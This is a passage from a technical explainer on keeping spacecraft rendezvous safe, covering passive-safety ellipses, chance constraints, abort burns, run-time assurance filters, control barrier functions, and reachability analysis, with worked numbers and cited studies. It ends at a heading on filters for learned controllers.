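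A trajectory plan that treats each burn as an instantaneous change in velocity can be unsafe if the engine quits partway through, as Elango, Vinod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit*. Their method models burns of 7.5 or 15 minutes and requires a safe coast from every moment at which the thruster might shut off. It does not cover thrust in the wrong direction. Passive safety assumes that the engines stop, so it fails if a valve sticks open. A 1-newton thruster that won't shut off changes the velocity of a 300 kg craft by 20 cm/s in one minute.

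Planners can also miss a collision that falls between two moments they check. At 1 m/s, a drifting servicer covers 600 m in ten minutes, enough to pass through a sphere of 200 m radius. Elango and colleagues avoid this by adding up any violation over the whole coast and requiring the total to be zero.

Even the downward push is safe only for a time. If the servicer's speed along the track is off by 1 mm/s in the wrong direction, the loop drifts forward by about 260 m a day, and its near end reaches the target after two days.

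### The safety ellipse

A safety ellipse makes this creep along the track harmless. The servicer swings up and down and from side to side once per orbit. The swings are timed so that it is farthest to the side when level with the target, and well above or below the target when it crosses the target's orbital plane. Seen from behind, the servicer circles the target. If it also drifts forward, it corkscrews around the target in what engineers call a walking safety ellipse.

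A small push can be enough to prevent a collision. A servicer at rest 100 m to one side of its target would drift into it after 24 minutes, but an upward push of 11 cm/s puts the servicer 100 m above the target by the time it crosses the orbital plane.

Relative orbital elements make such a path quick to check. They describe the differences between two orbits, and all but one stay constant during an ideal coast. Multiplied by the orbit's radius a, they become lengths: aδa is the difference in average height, aδλ the average distance along the track, aδe the size of the vertical swing, and aδi the size of the sideways swing. Two angles, φ and ϑ, fix the timing of the swings. Barbour and Schroeder, in *Fast Evaluation of Passive Safety in Near-Field Operations*, give the motion as:

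height = aδa − aδe cos(u − φ)

distance to the side = aδi sin(u − ϑ)

where u is the target's angular position around its orbit. If φ equals ϑ and the average heights match, the height and the sideways distance are never zero together. Leaving aside any distance along the track, the two craft are then always separated by at least the smaller of aδe and aδi. An onboard computer can compare that one number with the radius of the keep-out zone instead of simulating a day of drift. *Trajectory Design and Guidance for Far-range Proximity Operations of Active Debris Removal* (2024) credits the approach to D'Amico, and Borelli and colleagues list the GRACE, PRISMA and AVANTI missions among those that flew it.

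*Simulation Of Passively Safe Inspection Trajectories For Non-Cooperative Space Rendezvous* (Klionovska, Renaut and Rems, 2024) describes a German Aerospace Center simulation of an inspection built from these ellipses. A 120 kg servicer started 10 km behind a 250 kg satellite and used 0.42 m/s of velocity change to reach an ellipse with swings of 150 m. Shrinking the swings to 75 m took 0.13 m/s, and shrinking them to 25 m took another 0.08 m/s. Sunlight always fell on the same part of the servicer's path, so its camera saw only one side of the satellite. To see the other side, the servicer reversed both swings, which took another 0.08 m/s. The whole sequence took about 0.8 m/s. The simulation included drag, gravity irregularities and a camera that the Sun could blind, but it generated the camera's direction measurements by adding noise to the true directions, not from images.

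The simple check fails when the swings cannot stay in step. About 10 to 100 m from a rotating target, a servicer may have to keep up with a point on it, and the ellipse seen from behind can then tilt and narrow until it passes close to the target. Borelli and colleagues use a conservative test, which fits a polygon inside the tilted ellipse and requires the polygon to clear the keep-out zone. Barbour and Schroeder test the exact ellipse. They also resize the keep-out zone until it touches the ellipse, which shows operators how much margin they have, if any.

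### When the path is a spreading region

All these paths assume that the starting position and speed are known exactly, but a real servicer has only estimates. Berning and colleagues at the rocket company Blue Origin simulated an approach at an altitude of about 360 km, with starting errors that had a standard deviation of 40 m in each direction and 5 cm/s in speed. By the formula above, a height error of 40 m alone shifts the servicer about 1.5 km along the track in one orbit.

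Engineers therefore calculate a region that probably contains the servicer. They store the uncertainties, and the links between them, in a covariance matrix, P. If Φ is the matrix of coefficients in the coasting solution, the uncertainty after a coast is ΦPΦᵀ, where Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns swapped. The region usually stretches into a long ellipsoid. Every burn enlarges it, because thrusters never deliver exactly the commanded size or direction. Berning and colleagues assumed a size error of 0.2% plus 0.3 mm/s.

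No finite region is certain to contain the servicer, so designers use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering the keep-out zone. Berning and colleagues set the required probability of staying out at 99% and turned it into a distance:

distance from target ≥ R + b

R is the radius of the keep-out sphere, and b is the longest half-width of the region that contains the servicer with 99% probability. For motion in the orbital plane, b is about three standard deviations in the direction of greatest uncertainty, so if that standard deviation is 50 m, the planned coast must stay about 150 m outside the sphere. This buffer is conservative because it treats a long, thin region as a circle.

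This constraint shaped the approaches their program found. With the burn positions fixed beforehand, a two-hour approach took 3.53 m/s of delta-v. When the program could move the two middle burns, it found one that took 2.31 m/s, with the drift region after the second-to-last burn just missing the keep-out sphere. The fastest approach, which took 69 minutes and 3.41 m/s, was limited by the same constraint.

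A 99% figure may apply to each check separately rather than to all of them together. *Intrinsic Stochastic Successive Convexification on SE(3) for Chance Constrained 6-DOF Rendezvous* (2026) caps the total risk by dividing it among the constraints. With a total of 1% and a hundred constraints, each could have 0.01%. The 99% figure also applies only once control is lost. Goggin and Spencer combine the chance of a fault during each interval with the chance that the fault leads to a collision. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a leg, and 1% of the resulting coasts end in a collision, that leg contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000.

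Goggin and Spencer simulated a craft coasting straight through its target. At the moment the two coincided, the calculated probability of collision was still below 100% because the uncertainty region was larger than the target. A less certain position estimate can therefore make the calculated risk at that moment look smaller. The buffer avoids this problem because a less certain estimate requires a path farther from the target.

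### Passive safety near the Moon

NASA plans to run such calculations on board CAPSTONE 02, a pair of small spacecraft due for launch in late 2027. They will practise rendezvous in a near rectilinear halo orbit, a long loop around the Moon that takes about 6.5 days. The Earth's gravity matters there as well as the Moon's, so the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations don't apply and the onboard computer calculates Φ numerically. Down, Plaks and colleagues (2026), in *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, require 99% confidence that the spacecraft will stay outside a 200 m sphere for 48 hours after a complete loss of control.

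The main drawback of planning for a failure is that the vehicle must aim farther from its target. For the smaller of two thruster configurations, Down and colleagues assume a fixed error of 2.8 mm/s, plus 2.1% of the burn and a pointing error of about 1.4°. At the far end of the orbit, where the craft move in nearly straight lines, the fixed error alone causes a drift of 240 m in 24 hours. Allowing for 3.37 standard deviations, which gives 99% confidence in three dimensions, raises this to about 815 m. A servicer that made a single burn a day ahead would therefore have to aim about 1 km from its target, even with perfect navigation. Correction burns closer to arrival shorten this distance because their errors have less time to grow.

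The onboard program plans each burn as follows:

1. It finds the burn that brings the servicer closest to the target while keeping the uncertainty region outside the sphere at the arrival time.
2. It simulates the coast that would follow if no other burn took place, using a full model of gravity.
3. If the region enters the sphere at some moment, it adds a constraint for that moment and solves the problem again.
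4. If that fails too, it assumes a larger thruster error, which pushes the path farther out, and repeats the process.

On arrival, the program leaves the servicer with enough outward speed for 99% confidence that it is moving away, because a small error in a burn meant to stop it completely could leave it creeping inward. Allowing for the fixed thruster error alone requires about 9 mm/s.

Down and colleagues simulated 100 approaches near each end of the orbit. Those at the far end lasted 24 hours and needed three corrections. Those at the near end lasted eight hours and needed two, and every one finished less than 200 m from the sphere's surface. All the approaches met the safety constraints, although a design with a 2% failure rate would produce 100 runs without a failure about 13% of the time.

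Elango and colleagues report fuel figures for approaches in the same kind of orbit to Gateway, a lunar station that NASA has since turned away from. The servicer started about 1,000 km out and had to reach a point 500 m from the station within 48 hours. At every stage it had to be able to drift for 24 hours without entering a protected region, whose size shrank from 10 km to 1 km and then to 200 m. The indirect route used 26.3 m/s on average, ranging from 20.2 to 34.8 m/s. None of the 1,000 simulated runs broke the passive-safety rule, although the chance constraint required only 80% compliance, which shows that the method is cautious. It remains unclear how much extra fuel safety requires, because other planning methods start from different assumptions and Elango and colleagues could not compare them directly.

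### Choosing an escape burn

On some approaches, the servicer must use thrust to avoid a collision. Borelli and colleagues define active collision safety as staying outside the keep-out zone during an avoidance manoeuvre and throughout the coast that follows it. The coast is included because a burn in the obvious direction can carry the servicer back into the zone later.

If a servicer 20 m behind its target at 600 km altitude backs straight away at 10 cm/s, it sinks and overtakes the target, passing about 150 m beneath it 21 minutes later. If it pushes itself upward at the same speed, it swings as far as 390 m behind the target but returns to its starting point after one orbit. It can't get onto a safety ellipse with one burn, because a coasting servicer returns to the same height and sideways distance relative to the target every orbit, so one that starts on the target's track will cross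 that track again. The first burn can only make it cross far from the target.

An escape burn must therefore be one the thrusters can produce from the servicer's current attitude. Its exhaust must not strike the target, and the coast that follows must stay clear, with errors included, until someone can plan a second burn. A planner can choose the smallest burn that meets these requirements. The abort program for CAPSTONE 02 looks for the smallest burn that leaves the servicer moving away from the target with 99% confidence. Where motion is nearly straight, the servicer is then closest to the target at the moment of the burn. Moving away after the burn would not be enough in low Earth orbit, since the servicer that backed away at 10 cm/s also met that condition.

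The escape must also work after one failure, because an abort often begins when something has already failed. If a broken thruster reduces the 10 cm/s push to 1 cm/s, the servicer passes only 25 m beneath the target about half an hour later. Losing a thruster can also make the craft turn, since the remaining thrust may no longer act through its centre of mass. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis with each thruster, sensor and computer removed in turn, and add a spare wherever no safe burn remains. Spares don't help against a fault they share, such as the same programming error in both computers.

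Thales Alenia Space (2023) also requires an autonomous abort in the close phase, which needs a usable burn ready at every moment. A single burn planned in advance may not be enough if the target is tumbling, because the servicer has to circle with the target to stay in front of its docking point. If the target turns at 3° a second, it completes a rotation in two minutes, and a servicer 5 m away moves sideways at 26 cm/s. A retreat in a direction fixed relative to the orbit might lead away from the target now and into it a minute later.

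Tying the burn direction to the target's docking axis ensures that the servicer starts by moving outward, but "outward" might mean backward along the orbit at one moment and upward 30 seconds later, and the servicer would then coast along very different paths. A solar panel may also sweep through the retreat path. The computer therefore has to choose among several burns using the target's current attitude, or wait a few seconds for a safe direction if there is time.

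An escape can also endanger other spacecraft. A push of 10 cm/s along the track moves the servicer about 1.7 km from its predicted position in one orbit, and 26 km in a day. Other operators would still be checking their satellites against the old path. A bigger push protects the target better but takes the servicer farther from that path. Operators normally plan avoidance burns for a predicted encounter, so they can screen them before use. *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for designing these burns. A servicer that must leave within seconds cannot wait for screening, but its operator can screen the most likely escape paths beforehand and share the new path as soon as the servicer is clear.

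### The last metres

A capture path has to end at the target, so planners eventually have to drop the rule that a coasting servicer must miss it. *Intrinsic Stochastic Successive Convexification on SE(3) for Chance Constrained 6-DOF Rendezvous* includes this change in its equations, which apply the keep-out constraints only while the planned position is outside a docking cone.

If a servicer loses its engines near its target, natural motion doesn't have enough time to carry it clear. When it is 5 m behind the target and closing at 5 cm/s, orbital motion lifts it by only about 54 cm before it arrives, less than the width of most satellites. At this range, navigation errors that hardly mattered at 1 km may also be as large as the gap between a solar panel and the servicer's arm.

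*A Passive Safety Approach to Evaluate Spacecraft Rendezvous Mission Risk*, by Goggin, found that the best indicator of a mission's collision risk was how long the servicer spent on a path that would hit the target. Planners can shorten that time by approaching faster, but doubling the speed quadruples the energy of an uncontrolled impact and increases the distance the servicer needs to brake. Most planners therefore accept a slow final approach and rely on the onboard computer to detect trouble and fire an escape burn before a collision becomes unavoidable.

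## How does onboard software hold a controller inside its limits?

Run-time assurance splits the control software in two so that the onboard computer can catch a bad command before it reaches the thrusters. The nominal controller keeps generating commands to achieve the mission's goal. A simpler program, which engineers have checked more thoroughly, compares each command with the vehicle's limits and passes it on, alters it or replaces it. Catching a bad command this early often means a small correction is enough, without an escape burn that would end the approach.

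Fighter jets already use the same arrangement. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a collision-avoidance program levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The pilot was the nominal controller here, and the program could intervene without determining why the commands had become dangerous.

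The checking program doesn't depend on how the nominal controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the checking program again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent reason to trust the nominal controller. The checking program can also contain mistakes, as Starfish Space found when its fault protection switched off Otter 24C's radio.

### Four ways to intervene

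As with passive safety, being outside the keep-out zone now isn't enough. A servicer 10 m from the edge will enter the zone if its thrusters need 25 m to stop it. Engineers therefore look for the safe set, which contains only states (combinations of position, speed and so on) from which the vehicle can keep obeying its limits indefinitely.

With explicit monitoring, engineers work out a formula for the safe set before the flight, and the onboard computer only evaluates it. With implicit monitoring, the computer instead simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state, or from the state a command would lead to, and checks that the vehicle stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can remain. For a servicer, that place can be a closed coasting ellipse around the target.

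A switching program replaces a bad command with one from a backup controller. An optimisation program, or safety filter, looks for the permitted command closest to the original.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested all four combinations on one simulated approach. A 12 kg craft with 1 newton of thrust on each axis started 9.85 km from its target. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.2 m/s at docking, and a separate limit of 10 m/s applied on each axis. The nominal controller was aggressive and did not account for these limits. The computing times below are averages over 100 simulations, given as multiples of the fastest.

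| Type | How it judges a command | Response to a bad command | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Formula for the safe set | Backup command | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | Formula for the safe set | Nearest permitted command | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Backup command | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Nearest permitted command | 13.33 |

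All four methods kept the craft within its limits, but they behaved differently near the boundary. Explicit switching let the craft run up to the speed limit and then held it there. The two optimisation programs intervened earlier, and the craft never touched the limit. Implicit switching chattered, meaning it flipped rapidly between the nominal and backup controllers. On a real servicer, this could wear out valves and waste propellant.

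Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit monitoring wherever engineers can find a formula, and switching where computing power is limited. For operational use, they prefer optimisation if the computer can run it, because it interferes less and handles several limits at once better.

The test covered only speed limits, with no corridor or keep-out zone. The implicit programs forecast just 5 seconds ahead, although the craft would need two minutes to stop from 10 m/s. A longer forecast would give a stronger guarantee but take longer to compute, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

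A run-time assurance program also needs a rule for handing control back. All four programs in the comparison were unlatched, meaning the nominal controller regained control as soon as its commands were acceptable. A latched program keeps control until a set condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Dunlap and colleagues suggest combining the two types in stages. An unlatched program handles ordinary corrections, a latched one parks the craft on a closed ellipse if something looks wrong, and a last-resort mode points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

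The 2021 formulas are still in use. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which describes a US Air Force research programme, gives the same switching and optimisation rules. The programme's team also built a Python framework, because the more advanced filters are difficult to write by hand.

### A barrier around a keep-out sphere

A control barrier function is a formula that is positive when the vehicle is safe and gives a condition each command must meet to keep it safe. For a spherical keep-out zone, the obvious candidate is d, the servicer's distance from the sphere's surface, which is positive outside the sphere and zero at the surface.

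Distance alone doesn't work, because thrusters cannot change it directly. They change the closing speed, c, and the closing speed then changes the distance. By the time d is close to zero, it may be too late to brake. The formula therefore has to include the stopping distance. If the thrusters can always slow the servicer by a metres per second each second, it needs c²/(2a) metres to stop, so a better candidate is:

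H = d − c²/(2a)

H is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, or d if the servicer is moving away. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a spacecraft moving in a straight line and show that it encloses the largest possible safe set. Any state with a negative H leads to a collision whatever the thrusters do.

The servicer stays safe if H never falls below zero. One way to ensure this is to limit how fast H may shrink:

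H′ ≥ −γH

Here H′ is the rate of change of H, and γ is a number that engineers choose. If γ is 0.02 per second, H may lose at most 2% of its current value each second. H may fall only more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never reaches zero.

To turn this into a condition on the thrusters, let A be the servicer's acceleration away from the target. The closing speed then falls at the rate A, and the rate of change of H works out as:

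H′ = −c + cA/a

Substituting this into the condition and dividing by c gives:

A ≥ a(1 − γH/c)

The filter enforces this rule. Suppose a is 0.02 m/s², γ is 0.02 per second and the servicer is closing at 1 m/s. At 100 m from the zone, H is 75 m and the rule allows the nominal controller to speed up towards the target by 0.01 m/s². At 75 m it may no longer speed up. At 40 m the servicer must brake at 0.014 m/s² or more, and at 25 m, where H is zero, it must brake at the full 0.02 m/s². A larger γ would leave the nominal controller unrestricted for longer, but the servicer would then have to brake harder.

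Part of A comes from orbital motion rather than from the thrusters. At 600 km altitude, a servicer moving at 1 m/s relative to its target has a sideways acceleration of about 0.002 m/s² in the equations of relative motion, a tenth of the braking in this example. When this acceleration points towards the target, the thrusters have to counteract it as well as brake the servicer. Engineers therefore set the value of a somewhat below what the thrusters can deliver at full strength.

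#### When the speed reading is wrong

H depends on the square of the closing speed, so a modest error in speed has a large effect. At a true speed of 1.6 m/s, the same thrusters need 64 m to stop the servicer. If the navigation software estimates the speed at 1 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 25 m and commands full braking 39 m too late. Even with the thrusters braking at full strength throughout, the servicer enters the keep-out zone at about 1.25 m/s and stops 39 m inside it.

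The filter has applied its formula correctly at every step, and its record of H would show no violation until full braking began. If the nominal controller and the abort monitor use the same faulty reading, they won't detect the error either.

### Finding the nearest safe command

The barrier condition permits many commands, and the filter must pick one. It solves a small optimisation problem each time the nominal controller proposes a command, u_nom:

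minimise |u − u_nom|²

subject to e · u ≥ b, with u within the thrusters' limits

The command u is the acceleration the thrusters will produce, e is the direction directly away from the target, and e · u is the part of the command in that direction. The number b is the outward thrust that the barrier condition requires after allowing for orbital motion. If the nominal command already satisfies the condition, the software leaves it unchanged.

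With a single barrier, and thrust to spare, the solution fits on one line:

u = u_nom + max(0, b − e · u_nom) e

The filter adds just enough outward thrust to make up any shortfall. When the servicer is 40 m from the zone, for example, it must brake at 0.014 m/s² (ignoring orbital motion). If its nominal controller commands 0.010 m/s² towards the target and 0.005 m/s² to the left, the filter replaces the inward thrust with 0.014 m/s² outward and leaves the leftward thrust unchanged. A switching program would have discarded both commands, including a sideways correction that might have been keeping the servicer in its corridor.

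Each extra limit adds another condition of the same kind. Each condition divides the space of possible commands with a flat plane and rules out one side. The filter then searches the remaining commands for the one nearest to u_nom. This is a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones in milliseconds.

A filter of this kind responds only to the present moment. It doesn't plan a route to the target, so it can keep a servicer safe but also prevent it from ever arriving. Collision avoidance can cause the same problem without a barrier function. Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025), in *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated two small craft whose paths crossed. Under a method that compares the craft's exact shapes, each moved aside for the other and both got stuck for a while. In practice, small position errors would probably break such a deadlock.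 Parikh and colleagues turned to barrier functions to keep the craft apart, but a separation rule doesn't determine which craft should go first.

Some designers therefore rely mainly on a planner that looks ahead and keeps its own commands within the limits. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), a barrier filter for the keep-out zone is an optional last check on the planner's commands. It changes them only if the planner has made a mistake.

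### Filters for a servicer and its arm

Meinert and colleagues applied barrier functions to a whole capture, from the final approach until the gripper reaches the target. Their simulated servicer has 13 degrees of freedom. Its body can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, and its arm has seven joints.

Meinert and colleagues cover all 13 with three smaller optimisation problems instead of one large one. Smaller problems are quicker to solve. Different companies often build the flight control and the arm for a servicing mission, and separate filters let each team test its own part.

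| Filter | What it commands | Limits it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Force on the body, up to 7 newtons per axis | Cone-shaped approach corridor; minimum distance from the target |
| Attitude | Turning force on the body, up to 10 newton-metres per axis | Grasping point near the centre of the camera's view; turning rate |
| Arm | Turning force at each joint, up to 2 newton-metres | Joint angles; joint speeds; distance between the arm and the servicer's own body |

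Each limit has its own barrier formula. For a joint angle θ, it is:

(θ − θ_min)(θ_max − θ) ≥ 0

The product is positive only while the joint is between its two stops. To keep the arm from hitting the servicer, the engineers covered each link with three imaginary spheres and the servicer's body with one larger sphere. The distance from the centre of each link sphere to the centre of the body sphere must stay greater than the sum of their radii. The spheres are bigger than the parts they enclose, so this rule forbids some harmless positions. For limits on position or angle rather than speed, the formula also includes a stopping distance, as in the keep-out example.

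The filters run in a fixed order because each movement disturbs the others. The position filter first computes a force and passes it to the attitude filter, which treats it as a known disturbance. The arm's filter then receives both results.

In the main simulation, the target orbited at 600 km and tumbled at 0.08 radians (about 4.6°) per second. The servicer approached along the axis of the tumble, began to match the target's rotation after 60 seconds and reached out with its arm after 120. The engineers had deliberately removed the limits from the nominal controllers, which broke those limits when run without the filters. With the filters on, the servicer stayed within every limit.

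They then ran 100 captures with different starting distances and with tumbling rates of up to 0.15 radians (8.6°) per second. Every run stayed inside the corridor, outside the minimum distance and within the pointing limit. The three filters together took 1.59 milliseconds on average (a geometric mean) and 3.75 milliseconds at worst, and a new command was due every 100 milliseconds. A processor built to withstand radiation would probably be slower, but even in the worst case the filters could run 25 times slower and still finish in time. In the 2021 comparison, optimisation took about three times as long as switching among the explicit programs, but these figures suggest that the extra computing time need not rule it out.

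The arm pushes back on the body, but the filters do not account for this. Information passes only from the body's filters to the arm's. This did little harm in the 100 runs. While the arm was reaching out, the mismatch between the servicer's rotation and the target's peaked at about 0.045 radians per second, compared with up to 0.3 earlier, when the servicer was still matching the target's spin. A heavier arm or a faster reach could disturb the body more.

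The filters also include no margin for unknown disturbances; the only outside influences they account for are the commands they pass to one another. The limits on joint speed and torque caused most of the corrections to the arm's movements, so the runs provide little evidence of how well the self-collision rule works when the arm is about to hit the body.

The filters cover only the approach to a capture, because their equations no longer describe the motion once the two craft touch and push on each other. The simulation ends when the gripper reaches the grasping point. Meinert and colleagues leave contact forces to future work, along with formal guarantees for the period when the servicer slows the target's tumbling.

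### Working backwards from a collision

A barrier function requires someone to devise a suitable formula. This is easy for a sphere and a straight line, but much harder for a servicer that has to turn, brake and avoid a solar panel at the same time. Reachability analysis computes the safe set, so nobody has to guess it.

The calculation can run forward or backward in time. A forward reach set contains every state a vehicle could reach within a given time, using any thrust available to it. Grossi (2021), in *Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations via Reachability Analysis*, computed such sets in milliseconds by approximating them as ellipsoids. The servicer can then ignore obstacles outside the set, since it could not hit them in that time, and its sensors need to search only as far as the set's edge.

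A backward reach set contains the states that engineers want to avoid and every state that leads to them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (Hui, Kam and colleagues, 2026) treats collision avoidance as a game between two satellites. One tries to keep its distance, and the other, whose intentions are unknown, is assumed to do the worst it can. If the first satellite is outside the backward set, it can escape whatever the other does, so it can carry on with its mission until it nears the edge of the set.

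In the example, the first satellite could accelerate at 0.1 m/s² on each axis and the second at 0.05 m/s². In the worst case, the second accelerates toward the first, leaving the first a net advantage of only 0.05 m/s². This doubles its stopping distance from 5 m to 10 m at a closing speed of 1 m/s. Planning for this case is deliberately cautious, since a dead satellite could not accelerate at all.

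The guarantee applies only to Hui and colleagues' simplified model, which leaves out sideways motion and the uneven pull of the Earth's gravity. Two of their four escape manoeuvres are supposed to speed up or slow down the satellite along its orbit without changing its height. A single burn cannot do that, so the satellite would have to keep thrusting to hold its height.

#### Why grids run out

The standard method divides the range of each variable into steps and calculates a value at every point of the resulting grid. Hui and colleagues need only four variables, two for position and two for velocity. With 51 steps per variable, their grid has about 6.8 million points, which a computer can handle. Fully describing a docking spacecraft takes 13 variables: three for position, three for velocity, four for attitude and three for turning rate. With 51 steps per variable, that grid would have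 about 10²² points.

(These 13 numbers aren't the 13 degrees of freedom of the servicer with an arm. Describing that servicer completely would take 27 numbers.)

Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, replaced the grid with a neural network. The network estimates the set of states from which a craft can reach the docking port in time without hitting the target on the way, which is more useful for docking than a set of states to avoid. It was trained using the governing equation and simulated flights by a conventional planner. Training took about 28 hours, after which the network could supply a command in 16 milliseconds on a powerful workstation.

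In 10,000 simulated approaches with the full 13 numbers, the craft docked 98.88% of the time, collided in 0.58% of runs and ran out of time in the rest. A conventional planner on its own never docked in 500 attempts and collided in 27% of them. Some of the network's 58 collisions may have been unavoidable, because the random starting points excluded states inside the target or at the goal but still allowed a craft to start just outside the target, moving too fast to stop.

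The network's estimate of the safe set is an approximation. Thorup and colleagues could check it against a grid on a simpler problem with six variables. The network correctly labelled as safe 81% of the states from which docking was possible. It also labelled 0.15% of the other states as safe, although the coarse grid may explain some of these disagreements. Labelling an unsafe state as safe is the more serious error because it can lead to a crash, while missing a safe state only makes the craft too cautious. In 13 dimensions, nobody can list all the unsafe states that the network labels as safe.

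The simulations also had no disturbances, and the target did not tumble. For now, a servicer designer has to choose between a barrier function with a proof, which works only where someone can find a formula, and a learned set, which handles more complicated motion but has no proof.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind a barrier filter shows that if the servicer starts with H at or above zero and every command satisfies the barrier condition, H never becomes negative and the servicer never enters the zone. This holds for any nominal controller, but the proof depends on five assumptions, and a real mission can break any of them.

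The filter uses a model to predict how the servicer will respond to a command, so its guarantee depends on that model being accurate. If the thrusters deliver 10% less than the model predicts, stopping from 1 m/s takes nearly 28 m instead of 25 m. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can add a margin for disturbances up to a stated size, but the disturbance from a valve that sticks open is likely to exceed any reasonable margin.

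Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* that most work on barrier functions assumes that the system's true state is known. Their method surrounds the estimated path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one, and accepts a command only if the whole envelope is safe. The safety proof therefore holds despite errors in the estimate, as long as engineers know how large the errors can get.

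Such a margin can make a filter too cautious. In the braking example, a filter that allowed for a speed error of 0.6 m/s would start to brake in time in the case that went wrong. But it would never let the servicer come within 9 m of the zone, because even a servicer that appears to be standing still might be closing at 0.6 m/s. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) list excessive caution among the problems of earlier methods, along with cases in which no permitted command remains. They instead adjust the margin during operation, and demonstrated the method on a tracked ground vehicle.

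The thrusters must be strong enough to provide the braking that the formula assumes, because the servicer needs all of it at the edge of the safe set. Dunlap and colleagues derive a minimum thrust for their distance-based speed limit, but the published condition leaves out the spacecraft's mass. With the mass included, the thrusters must supply 0.29 m/s² in the worst case, when the craft is travelling at about 41 m/s at a distance of 10 km. Their 12 kg craft can manage only 0.083 m/s². The example still works because a separate limit of 10 m/s on each axis keeps the craft from going that fast.

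A servicer can guarantee enough thrust by keeping a tested backup manoeuvre available at all times. The filter simulates the manoeuvre and rejects any command that would make it impossible. Van Wijk and colleagues explain that a permitted command then always exists, because the servicer can start the backup manoeuvre.

That argument no longer holds if a thruster fails. Losing half the braking thrust doubles the stopping distance, so a servicer that was just inside its safe set is now well outside it. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (de Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) describes a program that plans for such failures. For each pattern of failed thrusters, it calculates in advance the states from which the robot could still reach the next point on its path. It then chooses the path with the best overall chance of success. The team tested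 the program on a floating platform with eight thrusters.

De Maddalena and colleagues' robot is meant to reach its goal despite a failure, so it favors paths on which it would coast straight to the goal if it lost all thrust. For a servicer near a satellite, that would be a collision course. The same calculation could instead show which escape burns remain after each failure, but a servicer's version would have to include orbital motion, which their work leaves out.

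The proof assumes that the filter checks the state continuously and responds instantly. A real computer checks at intervals, and the vehicle moves during each calculation. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a craft that could accelerate at 0.02 m/s² and whose commands took effect 0.05 seconds after each calculation began. An ordinary filter that ignored the delay briefly broke the barrier condition, though the craft stayed within its limits. A filter with a stricter condition, designed to cover the delay, never broke the barrier condition.

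The design by Ogri and colleagues also saves computing time by recalculating only when the safety margin is running down or the current command has drifted too far from the nominal controller's command. Over two minutes, it solved the optimisation problem 142 times, compared with 2,401 for the filters that ran on a fixed schedule. The method requires knowing the exact state and an upper limit on the delay, and there was little room for a longer delay. With their settings, a delay of more than about 57 milliseconds would require a margin that the thrusters could not always provide.

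**The filter works only if the servicer can obey all the limits at once.** Two reasonable limits may contradict each other. Suppose one rule forbids the servicer from firing its thrusters towards the target within 20 m, to protect the target from exhaust, but a barrier condition requires it to brake at 15 m, which means firing towards the target. No command satisfies both, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the filter has nothing to send.

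Engineers have to decide beforehand what happens when limits conflict. They can rank the limits, as Dunlap and colleagues do in their explicit switching program, where the distance-based speed limit takes priority over the general one. They can also let the servicer exceed a less important limit at a penalty, or have the filter order an abort. Conflicts are harder to resolve when the problem is split between several filters. In the design by Meinert and colleagues, the attitude filter has to work with the force set by the position filter. If that force makes it impossible to keep the grasping point in view, the attitude filter cannot request a different one.

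## What changes when the controller is learned or uses a language model?

The proof behind a barrier filter holds for any nominal controller, even one that nobody can fully explain, so these filters suit neural networks, which turn sensor readings into commands using thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to fly around a satellite and view it from every side. The larger type had 11 inputs and two layers of 256 nodes, for a total of about 70,000 weights.

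An engineer can read a conventional controller's formulas and work out how hard the craft will brake at any distance, but none of the network's 70,000 weights corresponds to such a rule. Engineers can test the network instead, but testing every state has the same problem as the reachability grids. Even for the six numbers that give position and velocity, testing 51 values of each would take nearly 18 billion trials.

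The training method is another reason for caution. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands in a simulation, scores the results with a reward formula, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. The formula for the inspection networks added 0.1 for each point viewed on the satellite's surface and subtracted 0.1 for each metre per second of velocity change, but it had no term for collisions.

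With a filter, engineers can verify a few conditions instead of the whole network. Dunlap and colleagues used six conditions to keep the craft from hitting the satellite or straying more than 1,000 m from it, make it slow down as it approached, and cap its speed at 1 m/s along each of three axes.

### Adding the filter after training

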